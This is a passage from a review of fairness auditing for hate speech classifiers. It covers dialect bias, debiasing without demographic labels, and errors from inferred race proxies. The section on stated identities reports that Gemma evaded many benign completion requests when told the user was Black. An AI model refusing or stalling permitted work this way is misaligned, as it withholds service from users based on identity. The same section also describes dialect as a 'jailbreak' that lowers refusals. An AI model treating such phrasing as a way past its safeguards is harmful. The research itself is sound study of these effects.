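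Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on judgments related to housing. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and the results were worst overall for Nigerian Pidgin. The stereotypes differed by dialect, so testing one dialect can't replace testing another.

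These experiments give some reason to expect that systems built on such models treat dialects unequally, but none of them measured how often a moderation system removes harmless posts. An auditor would have to run the paired texts through the moderation system itself to find out how large the difference is.

### Stated identities and dialect cues

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested whether telling a model who the user is has the same effect as writing in the user's dialect. If it did, auditors could skip the work of writing in dialect. They took 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics and asked two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete them. Each request came in six versions. Three described the user as a Black, Singaporean or white man who worked as a sales executive. The other three had no profile and gave the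 instruction in African American English, Singapore English (Singlish) or standard English. The two models produced 26,628 responses in total.

The table's first column compares the Black and Singaporean versions with the white one, and the second compares the two dialects with standard English. The refusal figures cover only Gemma because Qwen never refused.

| Measure | Identity stated | Identity suggested by dialect |
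|---|---|---|
| Refusals, in percentage points | Black +7.5, Singaporean −1.8 | African American English +0.6, Singlish −3.5 |
| Similarity to the Wikipedia text | Black −0.0084, Singaporean −0.0097 | African American English −0.0033, Singlish +0.0066 |
| Negativity compared with the Wikipedia text | Black −0.005, Singaporean −0.008 | African American English +0.006, Singlish +0.016 |

The two signals produced different biases. Stating that the user was Black made Gemma refuse more often and made the answers slightly less negative. Writing the instruction in African American English hardly affected refusals and made the answers slightly more negative. The differences in similarity and negativity are statistically significant but tiny.

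The refusal rate for dialect seems to be lower mostly because those requests leave out the profile. Haq and Saldías call the low rate a "jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training. But nearly 98% of the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 were outright policy refusals. Gemma evaded 630 requests with the Black profile, 116 in African American English, and 95 in standard English with no profile. Singlish was the only dialect with fewer evasions (16) than standard English with no profile.

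The dialect versions were also artificial. The researchers drafted them with the help of a language model and checked them against linguistic descriptions. Only the instruction was in dialect. Still, the result shows that, at least for these models, an auditor who tests stated identities can't assume that people who write in the associated dialect get the same treatment.

### When every identity term gets equal treatment

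Suppose the classifier in the example of 1,000 harmless posts ignores identity terms, so that swapping "Black" for "white" never changes a score. But it flags 30% of harmless posts written in a certain informal style and only 5% of other harmless posts. Group A uses that style in 60% of its posts, and group B uses it in 20%.

| | Group A (200 posts) | Group B (800 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Informal style | 36 of 120 flagged (30%) | 48 of 160 flagged (30%) |
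| Other posts | 4 of 80 flagged (5%) | 32 of 640 flagged (5%) |
| All posts | 40 of 200 flagged (20%) | 80 of 800 flagged (10%) |

The totals match those in the original example, including the 10-point gap. A suite of templates in standard English would not detect that gap, because every sentence is in the same style.

Defenders of text-based testing can reply that this is exactly what matched-dialect tests are for. Rewriting the informal posts in standard English would reveal that the style raises the flag rate by 25 points, which is reason enough to fix the classifier, whoever uses the style. The test does not reveal the gap between the groups, though, because that also depends on how much more often group A uses the style:

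gap = (0.60 − 0.20) × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.10

The second factor can be measured from the text alone, but the first requires knowing something about the authors. An auditor could estimate the first factor from a different collection of posts whose authors had stated their group, and those posts would not need hate speech labels. Multiplying the two factors works only if style is the sole reason the groups' flag rates differ, and the auditor has to know beforehand which style to test.

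### Artificial sentences

Hartmann and colleagues object that hand-written test suites and templates don't resemble real posts closely enough and go out of date as language changes. Borkan and colleagues found that real comments revealed more bias than templates did, which supports this objection.

When asked to mark unrealistic cases, HateCheck's annotators marked only 23 of the 3,901, and no case got more than one mark. That shows the sentences make sense, but not that people post them. A better defence of artificial cases is that their simplicity makes failures easier to interpret. If a classifier flags "No Muslim deserves to die" as hateful, nobody can blame sarcasm, missing context or a careless annotator. This makes artificial cases better than real posts for finding why a classifier makes mistakes, although real posts are better for estimating how often it makes them.

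### Reclaimed slurs

Testing the text is harder when the right label depends on the speaker. HateCheck includes 81 cases of reclaimed slurs and labels all of them harmless. Perspective correctly labeled none of the 19 cases with the n-word and none of the 32 with either of two slurs for gay men, but 73% of those with a slur for women. The BERT model trained on the Davidson corpus correctly labeled 89.5% of the n-word cases.

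HateCheck can give these cases a definite label because the wording suggests who is speaking, as when people use the word about themselves. Many real posts contain no such clue. Annotators in Chance and colleagues' study changed their answers about the same post when they assumed a different author, so a text-only test suite has no single correct label for posts that don't suggest who wrote them.

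One reply is that classifiers already fail on the clear cases, which an auditor can show without author labels. Another is to make the speaker part of the test by submitting each post twice, once with a note that its author belongs to the community and once with a note that the author does not. Haq and Saldías's results are a reason for caution, because merely stating an identity can change a model's behaviour. The auditor would therefore also have to attach the same notes to posts without slurs, to separate the model's reaction to the note from how it interprets the slur. Even then, the test would show only what the system can do when it is told who is speaking, and a platform that doesn't know its authors' identities couldn't supply that information.

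## The case for reducing bias without group labels

Most methods for fixing a biased classifier need a group label for every training example, and most text datasets don't have these labels. Some researchers have therefore turned to training methods that don't use them. With these methods, developers don't have to ask people about their demographics or assign them to groups. The methods might also help people whom the usual categories overlook, such as members of a very small religious minority.

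### What label-based methods do with the labels

Sagawa and colleagues' method needs group labels to identify the group that currently has the highest loss. Other common methods need them at different points.

Reweighting makes examples from small groups count for more in the average loss. In the standard version, which Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, compare with their own method, an example from group *s* gets the weight

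weight = 1 / p(s)

where p(s) is the group's share of the training data. If group A wrote 200 of 1,000 posts, each of its posts has a weight of 5 and each of group B's posts has a weight of 1.25, so the two groups count equally in total. Without labels, a developer who knows that group A wrote a fifth of the posts still can't tell which posts should get the 5.

Adversarial removal works on the classifier's internal representation of a text, the list of numbers it computes before reaching a decision. A second model, the adversary, learns to predict the author's group from those numbers, and training changes the classifier until the adversary fails. Without group labels to compare its predictions with, the adversary can't learn to predict the group, so it provides no useful signal for training the classifier.

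Concept erasure edits a text's representation directly by removing the directions that encode the attribute. A direction is a weighted combination of the numbers in the representation. Suppose a text's representation is (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) encodes the author's group. The text scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 in that direction. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the representation leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.

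*Null It Out* (2020) aims to edit a representation so that no linear classifier, meaning one that only adds up weighted numbers, can predict the attribute from it better than by always guessing the most common group. Its method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction that the classifier used, and repeats. Without labels, it can't train even the first classifier. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) instead calculates which directions have the highest covariance with the labels, meaning they rise and fall with the labels most strongly. Its method, SAL, needs relatively few labels, but it can't calculate covariance without any.

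A model can encode information about a user's demographic group even when the dataset has no labels for it. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 research by Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, who found that language models infer users' demographics from stereotypical cues in conversation. The models encoded these inferences in their internal representations, and the inferences affected their answers even when users had disclosed nothing. Pagan and colleagues found little sign of such inference from single posts, but a conversation contains more clues. If group membership leaves traces in a model's errors or representations, a developer may be able to use those traces to reduce bias without labels.

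### Minimising the loss of the worst-served examples

One way to protect unknown groups is to train on whichever examples the model currently handles worst. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe a simple version called conditional value at risk. The developer chooses a share α, such as 20%, and minimises the average loss of the 20% of training examples with the highest losses. For every group *g* that makes up at least that share of the data,

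average loss on g ≤ average loss of the worst 20%

If a group makes up exactly 20% of the examples, its average loss can't exceed that of the 20% with the highest losses. A larger group must also include examples from outside the worst 20%, and these can't raise its average above that level. Reducing the average loss of the worst 20% therefore lowers the upper limit on the average loss of every group that makes up at least 20% of the examples, including groups that nobody has identified.

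The ceiling may be far above a group's actual loss. In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly flagged 120 of 1,000 harmless posts. If each wrong flag counts as a loss of 1 and each correct decision as 0, the worst 200 posts include all 120 flagged ones, so the ceiling is 60%, while Group A's actual false positive rate was 20%.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proved a similar bound for a smoother version of this idea. Their method minimises

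average of ( loss − η )², counting only examples whose loss is above η

where η is a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.9 counts as 0.16, one with a loss of 0.7 counts as 0.04, and one with a loss of 0.4 doesn't count at all. They point out that the bound is tightest when losses differ a lot between groups but little within them. It is loosest when a group that does well on average contains a few people with very high losses, because training then concentrates on those people.

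The researchers were concerned about services that retrain on their own users' data. People leave when the service treats them badly, so the next model is trained on fewer examples from their group and treats the remaining members even worse. In a simulation with two groups that started out equal in size and accuracy, ordinary training usually caused one group's accuracy to fall rapidly after about 300 rounds. With the new method, that group's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

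They also built autocomplete software from tweets in African American English and Standard American English, and asked crowd workers to copy out tweets using it. The researchers then used the workers' ratings to simulate how each group of users would respond over time. For African American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would keep using the software rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. The researchers chose which dialect each worker copied, so the results may not reflect the views of people who write in that dialect.

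Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, because the examples with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have faced discrimination. Some of those examples may just have the wrong label.

Lahoti and colleagues try to avoid chasing such mistakes. Their method, adversarially reweighted learning, also has an adversary, but this one never guesses anyone's group:

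1. The main model, called the learner, trains on the data as usual.
2. The adversary sees each example's features and true label and gives it a score *f* between 0 and 1. It tries to give high scores to the kinds of example on which the learner does badly.
3. The scores become weights, and the learner trains again on the weighted examples. The two models keep taking turns.

The weight of example *i*, out of *n* examples, is

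weight(i) = 1 + n × f(i) / Σ f

Every example therefore keeps a weight of at least 1. The adversary in the experiments was a simple linear model, which can't single out scattered individuals and has to raise the weights of whole regions of the data. So the method assumes that disadvantaged groups occupy such regions, where other features and the true label predict group membership.

The researchers tested this on three tables of personal data, with no free text. The AUC for the smallest group rose from 0.875 to 0.942 on census data about income and from 0.824 to 0.832 on law school records. A linear model could identify people's race from the other columns at least 90% of the time in both datasets, but only 61% of the time in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, where the AUC of the worst-off group fell slightly, from 0.674 to 0.658. Hashimoto and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary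 training on the worst-off group in both the law school and COMPAS data.

Wrong labels remain a problem for both methods, as Lahoti and colleagues confirmed by flipping labels at random. This matters a great deal for hate speech detection. If annotators mark friendly posts in African American English as offensive, a model that correctly treats those posts as harmless has a high loss on them, and both methods would push it to copy the annotators' mistakes.

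### Training on a model's mistakes

Liu and colleagues' own method, Just Train Twice, needs only two rounds of training:

1. Train an ordinary model, but stop early.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model on the same data, repeating each listed example a fixed number of times.

The method relies on the fact that a briefly trained model tends to learn shortcuts first, such as treating the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. That model will then mislabel many harmless comments about gay people as toxic, and repeating these comments in the second round of training teaches the new model that the shortcut is unreliable.

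The researchers tested the method on Civil Comments, where the toxic and the harmless comments mentioning each of eight identities formed 16 overlapping groups. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.4% to 69.3%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.1%. The list of mistakes contained 96.9% of the training examples from the group on which ordinary training did worst. Only 7.8% of the list came from that group, but the group made up just 0.9% of the data.

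Sagawa and colleagues' method, which trains with group labels, reached 69.9%, barely more than Just Train Twice. However, their method can't handle overlapping groups, so the labels in that comparison recorded only whether a comment mentioned any of the identities. Liu and colleagues note that balancing toxic and harmless comments does about as well as the method that uses group labels. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from correcting for the rarity of toxic comments. The groups also depend on whom a comment mentions, so the result doesn't show whether Just Train Twice helps any group of authors.

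Across this task and three others, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points and closed 75% of the gap between ordinary and label-based training. It needed no group labels for the training data, but it did need them for a smaller validation set used to choose its settings. Minimising the loss of the worst-served share helped much less, with worst-group accuracy reaching only 60.5% on Civil Comments. Liu and colleagues think this is partly because that approach keeps changing which examples it focuses on. When they updated their own method's list of mistakes every 10 passes through the data in a bird-recognition task, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.1%.

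### Giving less weight to predictable examples

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, look for shortcuts in examples whose outcome is easy to predict. While the main model trains, a second model called a success detector sees its representation of each text and predicts whether it will classify that text correctly. The detector doesn't know what the task is. If it can still predict the outcome, Orgad and Belinkov reason, the main model is probably relying on something superficial, and the example should count for less:

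weighted loss = (1 − p)^γ × ordinary loss

Here *p* is the probability that the detector gave to the actual outcome, and γ sets the strength of the effect. If γ is 2, an example with *p* = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and one with *p* = 0.5 keeps 25%. The researchers also built a label-based version, in which the detector predicts the person's group instead of whether the main model succeeds.

They tested both versions on 100,000 of the tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had collected, classifying each tweet's sentiment as positive or negative. Group labels for African American English and Standard American English came from the Twitter users' locations. For each sentiment, the researchers took the difference between the two groups' true positive rates. They then combined these differences as a root mean square, which gives large differences more weight. With BERT as the main model, this gap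 fell from 26.7 points to 24.0 without labels and to 12.4 with them. Accuracy fell from 77.9% to about 76% in both cases.

On the task of predicting occupations from the biographies in Bias in Bios, BLIND left BERT's gender gap essentially unchanged (13.6 points before and 13.7 after), though it improved some other measures of fairness. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 82.6%. Labels didn't help much either. The label-based version cut the gap to 12.2 points, and the method from *Null It Out* cut it only to 13.1, which was not statistically significant.

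Like Just Train Twice, BLIND makes the examples that BERT gets wrong count for relatively more. On both tasks, its success detector reduced the weight of at least 94% of the examples that BERT got right, but of only 22% to 33% of those it got wrong. Race and gender also became harder to extract from BERT's representations as γ increased, although BLIND had no information about either. This is some evidence that the method can reduce biases that nobody has defined, but a developer without labels could not tell which biases it had reduced.

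### Comparing texts with descriptions of groups

DAFair, the method in *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2024), does not need demographic labels for individual people. Unlike BLIND, it specifies which groups to protect, using pairs of prototype sentences such as "This biography is about a man" and "This biography is about a woman". During training, it encourages the model to represent each biography as equally similar to both sentences.

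The method compares a text's representation with those of the two prototypes and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1. If a biography's similarity is 2 to the "man" sentence and 1 to the "woman" sentence, the shares are about 0.73 and 0.27. The method then adds a penalty for the distance between these shares and an even split:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ over pairs of KL(shares, even split)

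KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is about 0.11 in this example and would be 0 if the two similarities were equal. The setting λ controls the penalty's weight. The researchers had ChatGPT write 10 pairs of sentences for each task and used four randomly chosen pairs at a time, so that the result would not depend on one particular wording.

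Iskander and colleagues compared the method with Just Train Twice and BLIND on the same kinds of tweets and biographies. None of the three methods used group labels, and the main model was again BERT.

| Method | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gender gap | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: dialect gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.4% | 14.7 points | 79.2% | 25.3 points |
| Just Train Twice | 81.3% | 14.2 points | 78.1% | 23.7 points |
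| BLIND | 82.5% | 13.8 points | 76.5% | 22.7 points |
| DAFair | 82.3% | 12.3 points | 77.2% | 21.7 points |

DAFair reduced both gaps the most, but more than four fifths of each gap remained. Just Train Twice had done better on tweets in Orgad and Belinkov's tests, where it cut the gap to 19.4 points. In those tests, the researchers used group labels to choose between otherwise equal versions of the model, which may explain part of the difference.

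The researchers also measured how many labels a developer would need to do better than DAFair. Three concept erasure methods were less effective than DAFair with up to 100 labelled tweets or 1,000 labelled biographies, but more effective with about 1,000 tweets or 100,000 biographies. For a developer who could survey only a few dozen authors, writing prototype sentences may therefore be more useful than collecting labels.

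The method requires someone to decide in advance which groups matter and to describe them well. Iskander and colleagues acknowledge that a few sentences may not capture the diversity within a group. This may be a greater problem when the groups are those of a text's author rather than those of a biography's subject. A biography usually states or implies its subject's gender, while a post may have no obvious connection to a sentence describing its author.

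### Using names without assigning groups

In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) present a method that uses people's names to reduce bias without inferring anyone's race or gender, although they did infer race from names to measure the results on biographies. The method relies on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. The embeddings of names partly reflect gender, ethnicity and age, because people write differently about those with different names.

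The researchers tried two penalties that discourage a classifier from doing better for people with some names than for people with others. One sorts the names into clusters and penalises differences between clusters in the probability that the classifier gives to people's true occupations. The other penalises the covariance between that probability and the embedding directly. For each occupation, it is the length of the vector

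average of (p − mean p) × (name − mean name)

where *p* is the probability given to a person's true occupation and *name* is the embedding of the person's name. The classifier itself never receives the names, so it can later handle texts without them.

When the task was to predict high income from census data, the covariance penalty cut the gender gap from 29.9 to 16.3 points and the race gap from 12.0 to 8.0. The classifier's average true positive rate fell by only half a point. But the census records contained no names, so the researchers invented one for each person to match the recorded race and gender. These names gave the method much of the information that group labels would have provided.

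The improvement was much smaller on the biographies, which had real names. Of the two penalties, the cluster penalty reduced the gender gap more, from 17.3 to 16.5 points. Deleting names and pronouns without using either penalty reduced it to 11.1 points. Romanov and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training data that don't carry over to new examples. With names and pronouns deleted and a stronger cluster penalty, the gender gap was about 5 points on the training biographies but about 11 on new ones.

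### Erasing what profiles reveal

Many online platforms let users describe themselves in a short profile, which can reveal more than a name. Shao, Zhao and colleagues' method, H-SAL, from June 2026, uses these descriptions for concept erasure. The researchers developed it on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with an "About Me" section where users might mention a job, a university or a native language. H-SAL follows the same procedure as SAL, with the profile text in place of the group label:

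1. A language model converts each question and answer into a vector *x*, and the "About Me" text of the person who wrote the answer into a vector *h*.
2. The researchers multiply every number in *x* by every number in *h* and average the results over all *n* examples. This produces the cross-covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each number in *x* varies with each number in *h* (provided that both vectors average zero):

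 Ω = (1/n) Σ x hᵀ

3. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the directions in *x* that vary most strongly with the profiles. The strongest *k* of these become the columns of a matrix *U*.
4. The researchers subtract those directions from every text, as in the earlier two-number example but for *k* directions at once:

 x̂ = (I − UUᵀ) x

5. A simple classifier learns the task from what remains.

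A developer can find hundreds of directions with a profile vector, but only one or two with a two-valued group label. The same erasure covers every attribute the profiles reflect, so the developer doesn't have to repeat it for gender, country and so on. Once the developer has found the directions, they can apply step 4 to new texts without needing a profile.

The method assumes that the profiles and the texts carry overlapping information about the group. Shao and colleagues work out when such an overlap is certain. Let *a* be the correlation between a direction in the texts and a direction in the profiles, and *b* the correlation between that same direction in the profiles and the group. If none of the correlations is negative, the correlation between the texts and the group is at least

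ab − √( (1 − a²)(1 − b²) )

If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, this is 0.62, so the direction in the texts must also carry group information. If both are 0.7, the result is slightly below zero, so the direction may carry none. In the experiments, a classifier given only the profile vectors distinguished users with high reputation scores from those with low ones 62% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

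### The Stack Exchange results

To test H-SAL, the researchers built a benchmark from four sites, which cover programming (StackOverflow), computer use (SuperUser), mathematics and English. The task is to predict whether other users gave an answer a high score. Half the answers are in each category, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. No user appears in both the training and the test data. The groups here depend on who wrote the text, unlike those in Civil Comments. They are based on users' country, gender, display name, reputation and level of activity, though reputation and activity are not protected attributes.

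The gap is twice the standard deviation of the groups' true positive rates, combined across high- and low-scoring answers as in Orgad and Belinkov's measure. For two groups, this is the difference between their rates. The country comparisons cover the five most common countries on each site. In the main experiment, H-SAL removed 50 directions, while SAL removed only the few that the country labels could identify. The table shows results from a fairer comparison in the paper's appendix, where every method removes 50 directions. The results are averaged over BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with accuracy in brackets.

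| Site | Nothing removed | Random directions | SAL (country labels) | H-SAL (profile text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackOverflow | 11.5 points (67.4%) | 10.8 points (67.0%) | 3.4 points (66.8%) | 2.0 points (65.1%) |
| Mathematics | 9.7 points (61.0%) | 9.3 points (60.9%) | 6.9 points (61.0%) | 4.2 points (57.1%) |
| SuperUser | 7.0 points (63.4%) | 6.9 points (63.2%) | 3.2 points (63.1%) | 3.5 points (62.5%) |
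| English | 10.1 points (59.3%) | 9.2 points (59.3%) | 8.6 points (59.6%) | 9.4 points (57.8%) |

On StackOverflow and Mathematics, profile text worked better than country labels. Shao and colleagues suggest that a profile contains many related clues, such as place names and employers, while a label is a coarse summary. On StackOverflow, H-SAL achieved most of its reduction in the gap by removing five directions instead of 50. This cut the gap to 3.2 points, about the same as SAL, with an accuracy of 65.7%.

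The loss of accuracy is more serious than it looks, because the classifiers were not very accurate to begin with. On Mathematics, accuracy fell from 11 points above guessing to about 7. A classifier that guessed at random would have no gap, so part of the reduction in the gap may come from the loss of accuracy.

On the English site, H-SAL did slightly worse on average than removing random directions, but its effect varied by model. The gap fell from 13.0 to 6.3 points for BERT, rose from 6.5 to 10.9 for Llama, and barely changed for Mistral. The site has far fewer answers than StackOverflow, and the 95% interval for the gap after H-SAL is wider, at about 7 to 18 points compared with 1.5 to 3.5 on StackOverflow.

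The fairer comparison also weakens the overall case that profiles can do better than labels. In the main experiment, H-SAL left a smaller gap than SAL in 13 of the 20 combinations of site and attribute, and a larger one in five. When both methods removed 50 directions, H-SAL left a smaller gap in 10 and a larger one in eight, and its accuracy was lower in all 20. However, SAL isn't designed to remove that many directions, since most of them are unrelated to the labels. Matching SAL would still be a good result for H-SAL because it doesn't use group labels.

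The gender results are the weakest evidence. The researchers inferred gender by matching display names to lists of baby names from England and Wales, so the test can't measure the gap between people who identify as men and women. H-SAL reduced the inferred gap from 11.6 to 10.4 points on SuperUser, where the test set had only 376 answers, and from 9.9 to 9.5 on the English site, but on StackOverflow it rose from 0.3 to 1.5. When SAL removed 50 directions using the gender labels, accuracy rose on every site, by as much as 9.1 points on StackOverflow. Removing information would not normally improve a classifier that much, so these figures are hard to interpret.

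A platform could try H-SAL on its own moderation data, because it already has its users' profiles. Outside researchers would find that harder, because curators seldom release details that could identify authors, and an employer and home town listed in a profile can identify someone almost as easily as a name. Researchers with only the posts and their hate speech labels could still use BLIND or write prototype sentences for DAFair.

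## Do inferred labels give the right answer?

An auditor who infers group labels wants to measure the same gap between groups that they would find with self-reported labels. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Labels that are right for about nine authors in ten can shrink a gap by almost a third or double it, depending on which authors have the wrong label. Most research on this uses tabular data, such as loan applications and voter files, because these records sometimes include self-reported race. The mathematics also applies to hate speech classifiers, but the errors may differ in size.

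### Errors unrelated to the classifier's decisions

In the example of 1,000 harmless posts, the classifier flags 20% of group A's posts and 10% of group B's. Assume again that every post has a different author. Suppose the inferred labels are right for 80% of the authors labelled A and 90% of those labelled B. Suppose also that the classifier flags mislabelled authors as often as it flags other members of their true group. Then the measured rates are

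- authors labelled A: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%
- authors labelled B: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%

The measured gap is 7 points instead of 10, because each inferred group contains some members of the other. In general,

measured gap = (share of A labels that are right + share of B labels that are right − 1) × true gap

The factor here is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1, or 0.7. As long as the factor is above zero, errors of this kind can hide a gap but can't create or reverse one.

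### Errors related to how people write

Errors in the inferred labels are unlikely to be random if the classifier reacts to the proxy itself. Suppose half of group A writes in a dialect that nobody in group B uses, and the classifier flags 30% of harmless posts in that dialect and 10% of other harmless posts.

| | Posts | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, in the dialect | 100 | 30 | 30% |
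| Group A, not in the dialect | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Group B | 800 | 80 | 10% |

Group A's true rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%, so the true gap is still 10 points. But an auditor who uses dialect as the proxy compares the first row with the other two combined and measures a gap of 20 points. The dialect labels are right for 90% of authors, slightly more than in the previous example. They double the measured gap because the group A members they mislabel are the ones the classifier treats no worse than group B.

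A proxy that identified only the members of group A who don't use the dialect would err the other way. The measured rates would be 10% for group A and about 12% for group B, so the gap would appear reversed.

Sap and colleagues' results fit the dialect example. On two different sets of tweets, the score gap by inferred dialect was about three times the gap by self-reported race. A large dialect gap is still a problem for people who write in that dialect, but it doesn't measure how the classifier treats Black authors as a whole.

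### When photos and dialect disagree

Huang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by taking Twitter users' attributes from their profiles instead of their tweets. They requested 16 published Twitter hate speech datasets and obtained seven, in English, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. They reduced the labels to "hate speech" or "not hate speech", downloaded the users' profiles, and used Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, to estimate each user's age, gender and race from the profile photo. The English part of the corpus has 83,077 tweets by 64,067 users, while the Polish part has 10,919 tweets by only 86 users.

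To check the labels, the researchers selected 50 users per language and asked three crowd workers to judge each one. Face++'s labels matched the majority judgment 88.4% of the time on race, 82.8% on age and 94.4% on gender. Agreement on race ranged from 78% for Portuguese to 96% for Italian and Polish. Face++ classed 98% of the Italian users as white, so a program that labelled everyone white might have matched the majority as often for Italian.

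The crowd workers judged people by their appearance, as the software did, so their agreement doesn't show how the users identify. A profile photo may also show somebody other than the author.

Because race was hard to infer accurately, the researchers merged Asian, Black and Latino users into one "non-white" group. They then trained four classifiers. On the English tweets, the false positive rates for white and non-white authors differed by 5.6, 2.9, 6.3 and 0.9 percentage points. The BERT model with the smallest gap ranked tweets only slightly better than chance, so its small gap is weak evidence of fairness. The published measure doesn't show which group had the higher rate. If 90% of the labels in each group are right, as the English crowd check suggests, and the errors are random, the true gaps would be about a quarter larger.

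In the English tweets, two spellings of the n-word and the word "bitches" were among the ten words most strongly associated with white authors. Davidson and colleagues, who had inferred dialect, associated such words with Black authors. Huang and colleagues present this contrast as a reason to infer attributes independently of the text.

They have a point, because these words can make a tweet count as Black-aligned regardless of who wrote it. That could exaggerate the words' association with Black authors, but it wouldn't by itself make white authors appear to use them more.

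Merging Black, Asian and Latino authors into one non-white group might hide a difference between Black and white authors. Suppose the n-word appears in 10% of Black authors' tweets, 4% of white authors' and 1% of Asian and Latino authors'. If Black authors wrote a fifth of the merged group's tweets, the word appears in only 2.8% of that group's tweets, which is lower than the 4% for white authors.

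The word lists may also partly reflect which Twitter conversations the datasets' curators collected. The words most associated with non-white authors include "feminism", "feminists", "gg" and "freebsd", which look like the vocabulary of a few online disputes about women and technology. The researchers ranked words by mutual information, which measures how strongly a word is related to a group but not whether the group uses it more or less often than others. They don't explain how they then assigned each word to a group, so they may also have made a mistake at that step.

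Merging groups and the choice of tweets seem the most likely explanations, because either could produce the result even if every photo label were correct. The finding is weak evidence that white Twitter users write the n-word more often than Black users do, but better evidence that an auditor can reverse a conclusion by changing the proxy and the grouping. Finding out which version is right would require asking the users their race.

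### Turning probabilities into labels

Proxy methods such as BISG produce probabilities, and auditors can add errors when they convert these into labels. The issue became controversial in the United States after a regulator used BISG in a case that cost a car-loan company $98 million. Studies of mortgage data had found that the method tended to overstate racial gaps, and Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) tried to explain why in *Fairness Under Unawareness*.

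In one example, a bank serves two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The bank approves every loan in the rich neighbourhood and none in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. Assigning all residents to their neighbourhood's majority group gives rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. Counting each person towards both groups, in proportion to each group's share of their neighbourhood, gives the correct gap of 40 points.

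This weighted average works here because the bank's decisions depend only on the neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues show that, with enough data and correct probabilities, the error for group A is

measured rate − true rate = − (average covariance between belonging to A and getting the outcome, among people with the same proxy) / (A's share of the population)

If the bank favours group A over group B within each neighbourhood, the covariance is positive and the weighted average understates group A's advantage. If the bank favours group B within neighbourhoods, the weighted average overstates it.

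The researchers tested both approaches on about 17 million US mortgage applications with self-reported race, using only the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract as the proxy. Assigned labels overstated the gaps in approval rates, and weighted averages understated them. Raising the cutoff for assigning a label increased the overstatement, and a cutoff of 90% left 63% of applicants without a label. The lowest cutoff came closest to the true gaps, but only because two opposite errors partly cancelled out.

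Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, studies a third method, which is to run a regression on the probabilities themselves. The regression estimates how much the outcome changes as the probability of belonging to a group rises from 0 to 1. In the two examples of 1,000 posts, the proxy produces only two probabilities, so the calculation is simple:

estimated gap = difference in flag rates / difference in probabilities

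With random errors, authors labelled A have a 0.8 probability of belonging to group A, and the others have a 0.1 probability. The estimate is (18 − 11) / (0.8 − 0.1), or 10 points. In the dialect example, the probabilities are 1 and 1/9, and the estimate is 22.5 points. The table compares all three methods.

| | Random errors | Dialect as proxy |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 10 points | 10 points |
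| Assigned labels | 7 points | 20 points |
| Weighted average | 3.75 points | 10 points |
| Regression on probabilities | 10 points | 22.5 points |

The probabilities in this table are exactly right, yet each method gives at least one wrong answer. The weighted average is correct if the classifier flags both groups at the same rate among authors with the same proxy value. The regression is correct if the proxy is related to the flags only through group membership. Without any self-reports, an auditor can't tell from the data which condition holds.

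The true gap lies between the two probability-based estimates if two conditions hold. First, among authors with the same probability of being in group A, the classifier must flag those in group A at least as often as those in group B. Second, within each group, it must flag authors with higher probabilities at least as often as those with lower ones. A modest set of self-reports would be enough for a rough check of both conditions.

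Chen and colleagues also note that the weighted average is accurate when the proxy includes everything the decision depends on, which for a text classifier is the text. In principle, an auditor could therefore measure the gap correctly using probabilities calculated from the whole post, although Huang and colleagues avoided this kind of proxy. The probabilities would have to be accurate among harmless posts of every kind the classifier distinguishes. Existing dialect scores don't meet that standard because they estimate how much of a tweet is in a dialect, not the probability that its author is Black.

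### Results from voter, insurance and income records

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* found both kinds of error in one insurance dataset. The researchers matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. They used names and locations to assign each voter to the most likely racial group. By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters.

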